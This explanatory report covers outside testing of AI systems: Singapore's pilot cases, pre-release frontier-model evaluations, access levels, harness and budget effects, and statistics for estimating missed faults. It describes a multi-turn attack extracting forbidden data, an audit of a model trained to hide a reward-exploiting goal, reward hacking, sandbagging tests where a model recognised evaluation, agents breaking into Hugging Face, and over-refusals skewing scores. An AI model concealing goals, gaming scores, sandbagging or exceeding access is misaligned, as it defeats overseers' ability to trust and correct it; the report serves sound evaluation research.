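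The chatbot refused direct requests for forbidden data, and it refused an indirectly worded request at the start of a conversation. But when the same request followed several legitimate questions, the chatbot complied. A tester who tried only single questions, or only blunt ones, would have missed the fault. Knovel also found that the chatbot sometimes answered "unknown" when the company's records held a figure, and gave different figures for the same property. The case study's example of differing figures is weak, though, because it contrasts an average lease term of 0.0177 years with one of 0.02, which is the same number rounded.

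After City Developments made repairs, Knovel ran the tests again. The repairs had closed the route to forbidden data and made the figures consistent. But they had also made the chatbot harder to check, because it now refused to explain how it had reached its answers, though it had done so coherently before.

The other case is a voice-operated simulated patient that medical students at Nanyang Technological University practise on. Knovel asked it 29 clinical questions in warm, neutral and curt voices and found that tone did not change its behaviour, a drawback in a tool meant to teach empathy. After the university made changes, the simulated patient better resisted attempts to override its instructions, according to AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*. But updates also made its handling of English and Chinese unstable.

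These two cases are the most direct signs from Singapore that deployers acted on outside findings, and both show that a repair can damage something else. Neither includes a failure rate from before or after the repairs, so "closed" could mean that a thousand new attacks failed or that five did. Neither includes a comparison with what the companies' own staff would have found. The same firm ran both rounds, so a type of attack that it overlooked at first could easily have been missing from the retest too.

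### Scale and cost

Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred test cases, too few to reveal much about rare faults. According to AI Verify Foundation, the pairs spent so long deciding what to test and how that they had little time left to run the tests. Many needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours. Computing costs seem to have been small, though not every pair disclosed them.

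The effort in individual cases varied widely:

| Application | Test material | Deployer's effort | Tester's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital summariser | About 100 reports | About 30 hours, shared with the tester | Included in the 30 hours |
| Airport chatbot, attacks only | About 27,000 prompts | About 50 hours, plus a week for the chatbot's developer | About 50 hours |
| Property company's chatbot, including retest | About 1,000 interactions | About 50 hours | About 240 hours |
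| JobStreet feature | About 5,000 profiles for bias and 1,000 for invented facts | 4 workdays | 40 workdays |
| Simulated patient, including retest | 29 questions in three tones and two languages, plus attacks | About 1 week | 30 days |
| Thai staff assistant | 1,276 cases | Two people for about 4 weeks | Fewer than three people, about 2 weeks in total |

The companies counted their time in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the number of test cases explains little of the difference in time spent. PRISM Eval spent far less time on its 27,000 automated prompts than Knovel spent testing the simulated patient, largely by hand. On the JobStreet feature, AIDX spent 15 of its 40 days building and dividing up the test sets, 10 understanding the application and its inputs, and 10 analysing the results and drafting the report.

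Much of that preparation can be reused. Knovel keeps its test suites to run again after a repair, and AIDX recommends reusable test environments and templates to spread the cost over several products. Deployers can also make testing cheaper by designing products that are easy to test. JobStreet's feature accepts candidate profiles only in a fixed format, so AIDX had to work out how to hide an attack or hint at a candidate's background inside the permitted fields.

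## How outsiders test a frontier model before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Outside testers often get access only a week or so before release, while the developer may still be changing the model. By contrast, most products in Singapore's pilot already had users. A frontier model has no single job at which testers could check its reliability, so they concentrate on safety.

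### One test from start to finish

In April 2026 SecureBio examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. The question was how much the model could help someone misuse biology.

Outside testing begins with an agreement on scope and terms. OpenAI lets outside teams apply their own methods, under non-disclosure and approval terms like those METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio asks developers for a version as close as possible to the planned product, with its tools and safeguards, to see what an ordinary user would get. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if a user got past the safeguards.

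The developer then supplies a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development, which may differ from the version released to the public. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, a period with six weekdays. The newer checkpoint scored 53.2% on World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on OpenAI's next flagship, implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59% on the same test. The model may have changed in between, or SecureBio may have run the test differently.

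Developers train a model to refuse some requests and use separate filters to block others before or after the model sees them. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for the GPT-5.5 test, but the checkpoints still refused many requests. SecureBio had a set of nine tasks in which the model designs a protein with specialised software. The newer checkpoint refused most of these so often that SecureBio found it hard to conclude anything from the remaining runs. Some refusals were only partial. The model declined, suggested a safer alternative, and then solved much of the original task under the alternative's name.

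For GPT-5.6 Sol, two months later, OpenAI also supplied a version without the trained refusals. One task measured whether a model could get around the checks that companies run before making DNA to order. The unrestricted version did better than any other model SecureBio had tested, though it used a known method that a criminal would find inconvenient. The version meant for launch refused the task. Testing only that version would have shown that the refusal worked, but not how well the model could do the task without it.

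SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in three ways. It ran four sets of exam questions, on which the model beat every human expert who had taken them except one specialist, who had answered only two questions. It set longer tasks in which the model used software tools. Three of its scientists, with 36 years of combined laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours in conversation with two checkpoints of the model. Records of the longer tasks showed that the model's biology was strong, but that it sometimes fell short because of simple mistakes in using its tools, such as badly indented code. Scores alone would not have distinguished these mistakes from gaps in knowledge, which are probably harder for the next version to overcome.

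Some testers also see the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate steps it writes before it answers. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given this access to METR and to Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI systems. The traces can help testers tell whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it or is deliberately underperforming.

Finally, SecureBio writes a report and shows a draft to the developer, which can point out confidential business information but, under SecureBio's rules, cannot remove unfavourable results. In its GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan sophisticated work remained a critical concern. It said it had not systematically tried to break the safeguards and did not know whether they would hold against a determined user. It also could not fairly compare the model's refusals with GPT-5.4's, because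 the GPT-5.4 figures included the effect of filters that OpenAI had switched off for the GPT-5.5 tests.

### Access sets what a tester can find

Testers distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access they can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals. White-box access opens everything, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works) and the ability to retrain it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, combine these with the information a tester receives to define three access levels:

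| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the test |

Deeper access lets testers learn more about a model. To estimate how likely a model is to give a certain answer, a black-box tester has to ask the question many times. A grey-box tester may be able to see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, a tester can retrain the model to see whether an ability it seems to lack is absent or only suppressed. Outsiders can also use the developer's own results and descriptions of its safeguards to find where the in-house tests were thin.

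Giving outsiders access to a model creates security risks for developers, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers could leak ways around the safeguards, and that someone could use the model's output probabilities to work out its size. They suggest controlled interfaces that allow deep tests without handing over the model itself, along with temporary accounts and audit trails. They think the risks are probably manageable.

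An experiment at Anthropic gives the most direct evidence that access changes what testers find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate the model. They first trained it on invented documents about errors made by reward models, the programs that developers often use to score answers during training. One such error was favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the errors and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit errors that it had only seen in the documents, so it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models, even when that made its answers worse for the user.

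Three of the four teams could inspect the model's internals and search its training data. All three found the hidden goal, using this access along with other methods, such as provoking the model with unusual prompts. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the goal.

Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps, and the fourth may have been unlucky or less skilled. The other three had both the internals and the data, so the result doesn't show which helped more. The data also contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. If a bad goal arose by accident, there might be no such documents to find. The experiment does show that a model can conceal a goal from capable people who see only its answers, and that deeper access can expose it.

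Readers of a report also need to know how far they can rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade the confidence an audit can provide:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at risks across the whole company.
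- **AAL-3** goes further in both directions, with auditors taking fewer of the company's claims for granted and covering more of its systems and procedures.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. So even in a good audit today, the auditors have to trust the company about much of what they cannot check.

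### How much time testers get

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. SecureBio had four business days with the model, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to and far short of the 20 in the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its work.

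Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. In a few days, a tester can run its existing tests, but it needs longer to design new ones for a model that behaves unexpectedly, find out why a run failed or repeat doubtful results. Longer testing takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release, and competitors may release their models first.

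The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations that includes SecureBio, wrote AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. An evaluator that follows it should have enough technical access and time to answer its questions, and should disclose in its report if it did not. It should choose its own methods and control the analysis and writing. The developer may not control the evaluator financially or organisationally, and the evaluator should disclose other conflicts of interest. The evaluator should also report which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, and on which version of the model. It may withhold dangerous or confidential details, but must say whether the omissions affect its conclusions.

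The standard binds only the tester. It did not get SecureBio more days to test Astra, but it led SecureBio to publish how few it had, so that readers could discount the result. Critics of the standard think its disclosures also fall short. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the test, but not whether they recently did or are about to. He writes that in a METR assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No" although one evaluator was discussing a job with the company.

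Giving testers more days before launch would not solve every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened long before any final version existed. Developers use their models internally for months before the public does, and during that time the risk depends on the company's monitoring and permissions as well as on the model. This is the argument for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies promised such access.

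*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the British research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. These would cover how the company monitors the agents it uses internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models behave as intended. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, also asks companies to take in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Apollo Research, which hopes to do such work itself, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't influence the company's decisions.

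### Why a score depends on the harness and the budget

In early tests of language models, the tester asked a question and marked the answer. Current models also act as agents, working through long tasks in many steps, and someone has to write the software, called a harness, that connects those steps. The harness gives the model its instructions and tools, runs the commands it issues, returns the results and controls what happens after an error.

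The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the record of earlier steps eventually grows too large. A simple harness may drop the oldest part, which could include a password the model found an hour earlier. A better harness uses compaction, periodically condensing the record while keeping what still matters. OpenAI reported in its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction. A tester without it would have reported weaker performance from the same model.

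The token budget has a similar effect. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in one of its simulated cyberattacks, results improved by up to 59%. They were still improving at the largest budget, so the test showed what the models could do with that many tokens, not the limit of their abilities.

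For dangerous abilities, OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate. The calculation is simple if attempts are independent:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

An attack that rarely succeeds can still be affordable for many criminals. For example, if it succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $30, an attacker who keeps trying would pay on average $30 / 0.02 = $1,500 for a success.

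The right harness also depends on what the tester wants to claim. To estimate the most a model can do, a tester should adapt the harness to that model and give it a generous budget. To compare two models, the tester should use the same harness and budget for both, even if this makes one look weaker than it is. METR's time-horizon measure takes the second approach. It estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at a given level of reliability, with length defined as the time people need to do them. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it retested models so that their scores remained comparable.

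OpenAI asks those testing its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, its coding agent, since many users will reach the models that way. This makes testers less likely to underestimate the models. But a developer's agent may work best with that developer's models, so the results are a poor basis for comparing companies.

If a company claims that its safeguards can withstand experts, the tester needs an expert's tools and patience. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, its specialists built a custom harness to strengthen their attack. A tester who tried just simple prompts could support only a much narrower claim. OpenAI notes that too large a budget can also mislead, by making an attack look more likely or more severe than it would be in practice.

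### How a score can be wrong

Even with a good harness, a model may earn points by exploiting a gap in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work, which is called reward hacking. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successful runs had used shortcuts, and with those removed, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. This correction depends on human judgement about which shortcuts count as cheating, so OpenAI recommends that reports show what the reviewers disqualified and why.

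Refusals, by contrast, lower scores. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released to approved organisations in October 2026, is the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra, with the same knowledge but looser limits on what it will answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on OpenAI's in-house test of knowledge relevant to biological risk and got 63.3% right. Rosalind refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right.

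How a tester counts refusals can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI treats 80% on this test as one sign of "High" capability. Rosalind falls just short if refusals get no credit, but scores 85.0% when OpenAI counts them as correct to allow for knowledge the model may be withholding. SecureBio leaves refused questions out. This can inflate the score of a model that answers only a few, so SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report marks the scores of models that refused a large share.

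The test questions may also be in a model's training data, or the model may find them on the web during the test. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on shared tasks. SecureBio also puts unique strings of text in its tests. If one appears in public, the questions have probably leaked.

Outside testers also make mistakes. In late 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. But Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended. The result is still informative about an attacker who is already inside the network, but less so about one starting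 outside, and the institute plans to test the two cases separately. SecureBio's score for Astra on World Class Bio also had to be corrected, from 61.6% to 59.2%, according to Infobae. Astra had been able to search the web during the test, while the comparison models had not.

### Models that recognise a test

Reviewers can catch a shortcut or a wrong setting by reading the records. Good behavior is harder to interpret when the model may have detected that it is being tested. Apollo Research ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. In the test, a high score might lead the developer to erase some of the model's abilities or block its release, so failing on purpose could help the model avoid both.

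GPT-5.5 answered correctly despite the threat, scoring 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But Apollo also read the reasoning traces. In 52% of the samples with the threat, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. It found such signs in 0% of the comparison samples, which didn't include the threat.

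So GPT-5.5 may have no inclination to sandbag, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Its near-perfect scores offer some reassurance, because they mean it also answered correctly in nearly all the samples where it showed no written suspicion. However, a model may suspect a test without writing it down. A tester who saw only the answers, and not the traces, would have reported that the model passed and missed this uncertainty.

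Researchers disagree about how serious a problem it is when models can tell that they are being tested. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching, NPR reports. The latest Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls for tests that still work on such models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, is less worried about current models. He told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that they do not game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. But he also said it is very hard to make sure that results are informative beyond the test settings.

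### What a clean result supports

A clean result means that testers with a particular level of access, harness, budget and number of days did not get a particular version of the model to do a certain thing. The result is stronger evidence if the testers could remove the safeguards, use the strongest known methods and read the reasoning traces, and weaker if the model refused much of the test or its results were still improving when the budget ran out.

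The number of attempts matters as well. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

In one of its GPT-5.5 tests, SecureBio ran each task ten times. A model that failed all ten runs of a task could still have a success rate of up to about 26% on it. To lower that limit to 1%, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the limit would apply only to the tester's own methods, and an attacker with better methods might succeed on the first attempt.

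A clean result also stops applying when the developer changes what was tested. The UK AI Security Institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, and OpenAI then changed the protections. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version. OpenAI said its own campaigns with outside red teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious bypass they had verified. That may well be true, but the institute could not confirm it.

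## Ways to measure what an outside test adds

An outside test adds whatever would not have happened without it. Measuring this means comparing outcomes for the same product with and without the test. Only one of those cases ever occurs, so every method has to estimate the other.

The quantity to estimate is

added value = sum over all faults of (chance that the outsider finds the fault first × chance that the company then fixes it × harm avoided) − cost − new risks

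An outside tester is the first to find a fault if it does so before the company's own staff, a user or an attacker would have. The test prevents harm only between the repair and the day the company would have made the same repair anyway. If a fault costs customers $10,000 a week and the staff would have fixed it three weeks later, the test saved customers $30,000. If nobody would have found it, the saving lasts until the product closes or a later version brings the fault back.

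The chance that a company will fix a reported problem may be low. The Belfer Center found no documented response to 86% of significant findings about leading models. If companies fixed only the problems in the other 14%, outside findings would deliver about a seventh of their potential value.

An outside test requires a fee and staff time to help the tester, and it may delay the launch. It can also create new risks, such as leaked data or attack methods, and repairs that break something else, as when City Developments' chatbot stopped explaining its answers. A clean report can do harm if people stop checking because of it.

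Here is the formula at work on an invented bank chatbot with three faults:

| Fault | Outsider finds it first | Bank fixes it | Harm avoided | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes an old fee | 10% | 90% | $5,000 | $450 |
| Shows one customer another's data | 40% | 80% | $300,000 | $96,000 |
| Answers badly in Malay | 60% | 20% | $50,000 | $6,000 |

The faults add up to $102,450. If the test costs $60,000 in fees and staff time, and the new risks come to $10,000, the bank gains $32,450. Almost all of the $102,450 comes from one fault, the data leak. If the chance of fixing it were 40% instead of 80%, the bank would lose $15,550 on the same test.

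The formula leaves out the value of a test that leads a company to postpone a launch or a buyer to choose another product. It also leaves out the more careful testing that staff may do when they know outsiders are coming. Money is also a poor measure of the harm from a missed polyp. A hospital could use severity scores instead of dollar figures, which would let it compare two testers but not decide whether either was worth the fee.

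### Comparing fault lists

Comparing two lists of faults gives a rough estimate of the chance that an outsider finds a fault first. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist marks one catch, releases it, and counts the marked fish in the next catch. Software engineers use the same reasoning to decide whether to keep inspecting a document or program.

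Suppose, in an invented case, that a company's staff find 40 faults. An outsider who works separately finds 25, and 10 of these are also on the staff's list. The staff therefore found 10 of the outsider's 25, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the faults there are, the total is

40 × 25 / 10 = 100

| | Faults |
|---|---|
| Found by both | 10 |
| Found only by staff | 30 |
| Found only by the outsider | 15 |
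| Found by neither | 45 |
| Estimated total | 100 |

The outsider added 15 faults, so the cost of each new fault is the fee divided by 15, not 25. The company can also use the table to decide whether to hire another firm. The outsider found a quarter of all the faults, so another firm of equal skill would probably find about a quarter of the remaining 45, or 11 new ones.

The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, so it comes out too low if both teams look in the same places. Suppose both start from the same public collection of attacks, and 20 of the outsider's 25 faults are already on the staff's list. The formula now gives 40 × 25 / 20 = 50 faults. The two teams have found 45, so only five seem to be left, when there are actually 55 left. The overlap is large because some faults are easy for anyone with that collection to find, and the hard ones appear on neither list.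 This error is likely because testers of generative AI often share benchmarks, attack methods and judge models.

Other testing practices raise the estimate. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming, describes outside testers negotiating their plans with clients whose priorities limit the scope, and red teams under pressure to find something new instead of thoroughly testing known weaknesses. An outsider who avoids known faults will find few of the ones the staff found. If the two share only four faults, the estimate rises to 250.

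For a fair estimate, the in-house and outside teams should test the same version of the product with the same scope, and neither should see the other's list of faults until both have finished. But sharing the in-house results is good testing practice because it lets the outsider go straight to the gaps, so it is hard to measure what the outsider adds and find as many faults as possible in the same test. A compromise is to keep the lists apart for the first few days and then share them.

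Small counts make the estimate unreliable even when the searches are independent. If the two teams shared 7 faults instead of 10, the estimated total would be 143, and if they shared 13, it would be 77. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), a software engineering case study, the method needs at least four inspectors to give suitable results, while a company with one in-house team and one outside firm has two.

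The company also has to share its list, at least with someone who can match its entries to the outsider's. The calculation in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) requires the number of defects found only by one inspector, only by the other, and by both. Outside reports usually contain only the outsider's findings, so a reader cannot do the calculation.

Matching the entries takes judgement too. If a chatbot gives a hundred rude replies, that might be one fault or a hundred. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not deal with it. Two prompts that reach a customer's data through the same missing permission check would then count as one fault.

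There may be no fixed total of faults to count. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computing that the number of undiscovered security faults in ordinary software is, in practice, unlimited. No general procedure can decide every interesting property of every program, so no one can ever complete the list of faults. He recommends spending on fast repairs and on systems that can survive an attack, while continuing good engineering. If he is right, and if his argument also applies to language models, the 45 faults that neither team found are only those within reach of the two teams' methods. The 15 faults that the outsider added are real whether or not he is right.

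Li and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating a chance instead of a total. They ask how likely the next session is to show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic estimate, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 2,000 sessions, the chance is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%. Users of a product with 50,000 sessions a day would then run into failures of kinds not seen in testing about 300 times on the first day. A company that does this calculation after its in-house tests can see whether much is left for an outsider to find.

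A developer who recalculates the estimate after every batch and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. Li and colleagues derive an upper limit that holds however often the developer recalculates. On records of real sessions with coding agents, it was tighter than a standard estimate corrected for repeated checks. The limit applies to ordinary use, and attackers don't behave like average users. It also treats all failures alike, though the rarest may be the worst.

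### How many trials a rare fault needs

If a fault appears in a share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* trials is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

because (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that every trial misses it.

Part of an outside test's value is the chance that it catches a fault the staff missed. Suppose a fault appears once in 1,000 trials, the staff have run 500, and an outsider then runs 3,000. The staff had a 39% chance of seeing it and the outsider a 95% chance, so the chance that the staff missed it and the outsider caught it is 0.61 × 0.95, or about 58%. But the company could have got the same benefit by running another 3,000 trials of the same kind itself. Extra volume is worth buying from an outsider only if the outsider is cheaper. Otherwise, the outsider has to use questions or attacks that expose faults more often than the company's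 own.

It is easy to get this arithmetic wrong. In a guest piece in the Singapore pilot's main report, which AI Verify Foundation published, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that testers can catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence by trying about 10,000 prompts in each category of risk. The formula gives

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

A tester who followed the advice and ran 10,000 prompts would miss the fault more than a third of the time, because 10,000 prompts produce one such failure only on average. To have a 99.99% chance of catching it, the tester needs about 92,000 prompts. Mohiuddin argues more broadly that testers cannot find rare failures by brute force and have to search more cleverly, and the correct number strengthens his argument.

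| The fault appears in | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Trials for a 99.99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trials | about 300 | about 920 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 9,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 92,000 |

Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases. With 300 cases, a tester has a 3% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 10,000 trials.

If a product passes 300 trials without a failure, the test puts its failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. The true rate could easily be 0.5%, since a product with that rate would pass 22% of such tests. At 0.5%, a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day would give 50 bad answers daily on average. The trials also have to be independent and typical of real use, and 300 rewordings of one question are closer to one independent trial than to 300.

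*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strongly a clean test result suggests that a model is safe. It compares two models, one of which gives harmful answers half as often as the other. If the worse model fails on 1% of prompts, the safer one is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a harmful answer. If the worse model fails on 0.1% of prompts, the safer one is only 1.3 times as likely to do so, which makes a clean result very weak evidence. If the worse model's failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds that the tested model is the worse one. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms, but that companies need some other kind of evidence for rare, catastrophic ones.

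A skilled attacker can provide more evidence than a large benchmark. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team breaks 90% of weakly protected models and 10% of well-protected ones. If that team fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is weakly protected fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of questions would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm that appears once in 1,000 answers. But if the team instead breaks 85% of well-protected models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Red teams often advertise their success rates, but a client also needs to know how often they fail against good defences to interpret a failed attack.

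### Re-measuring a company's claim

Sometimes an outside test provides a corrected score rather than a list of faults. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which most rival models scored about 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, got about 10% when it ran the public version of o3 after its release the following April (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

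Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's results and Epoch AI's: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, it may have given the model more computing power, or the results may differ because OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI did not accuse OpenAI of misreporting.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports a similar fall on a set of abstract puzzles. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, scored a preview of o3 in December at 76%, or 88% with the limits on computing power lifted. The o3 that OpenAI released in April scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models and that the public version would get less computing power. It also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the puzzle dataset.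 Since the tester and the puzzles stayed the same, most of the fall must have come from changes to the product. The model had also changed between the two FrontierMath tests, which probably explains part of that gap.

Both scores may have been right, but for different systems. The system that scored 25% was not on sale, so the 10% score was more useful to a customer deciding whether to use o3. Epoch AI's check gave people outside the company a more accurate picture of the product. It did not make o3 better at mathematics, so it counts as no repaired fault in the value formula.

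An outside test result can also be wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models, though the rankings stayed similar, so the 10% probably understated o3's ability. Epoch AI had already raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because newer models kept running out of tokens. The best model in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, solved 87% of the problems in the main set.

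The check was also not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the problems, and could see the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. The outside tester can use the holdout to check whether this access matters. If a model does much better on the problems whose solutions its developer has seen, the higher score is suspect.

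The claim being tested may also change. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its Astra model and found that the score listed for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. Astra's own score on a newer ARC Prize test rose from 98.6% in the draft sent to journalists to 99.99% in the published version. OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and the final text were normal. ARC Prize separately measured Astra at 99.9% when the model had an especially powerful setup. This outside check supported OpenAI's claim and gave readers more reason to trust the figure than the changing page alone. Evaluators who re-measure a score need to record the version and hour of the claim as well as the version of the model.

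### How far testers disagree with each other

A gap between a company's score and an outsider's is meaningful only if it is larger than the gap between two honest outsiders. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes measured this. They all tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks, and Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores:

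| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, before the check | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after the check | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

On the mathematics questions, the institutes gave the model the same number of worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their results still differed by more than five points. After sharing their code and reading one another's transcripts, they traced the difference to the limit on the length of the model's answers and to how their programs extracted the final answer. Once they fixed these, Singapore's score for the same model rose by more than six points.

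On the reading test, which includes questions that have no answer in the passage, the scores differed because of the teams' choices, not because of a mistake. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave basic ones. Its score was more than nine points above the British team's. Each of these two teams reported a margin of error of less than half a point, but those margins cover only the random variation when a team repeats its own test. They do not cover the effect of choices made before testing began, which was about twenty times as large here.

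A five-point gap between an outside score and the company's higher one may therefore come only from a different way of asking the question. The 15-point gap on FrontierMath reflects more than that, but not all of it is error or exaggeration. Testers can narrow the possible explanations by repeating the test in the company's exact setup and then in their own. The difference between those two results comes from method. Any gap between the company's figure and the result in the company's setup needs another explanation.

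The institutes, which now work together in a larger network, have since agreed that evaluators should publish enough about their methods and choices for others to repeat the work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to models, among the questions still open. Two testers of a product such as the hospital summariser therefore have no agreed procedure to follow.

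### Before and after, with a comparison group

To find out whether outside testing makes products better, a researcher could measure them before the test and again some months later. But products also improve without testing, so the researcher needs to measure a group of untested products too. Suppose the error rate falls from 12% to 5% in the tested products and from 11% to 8% in the untested ones. The tested group improved by seven points and the untested group by three, so the researcher would attribute four points of the improvement to the test.

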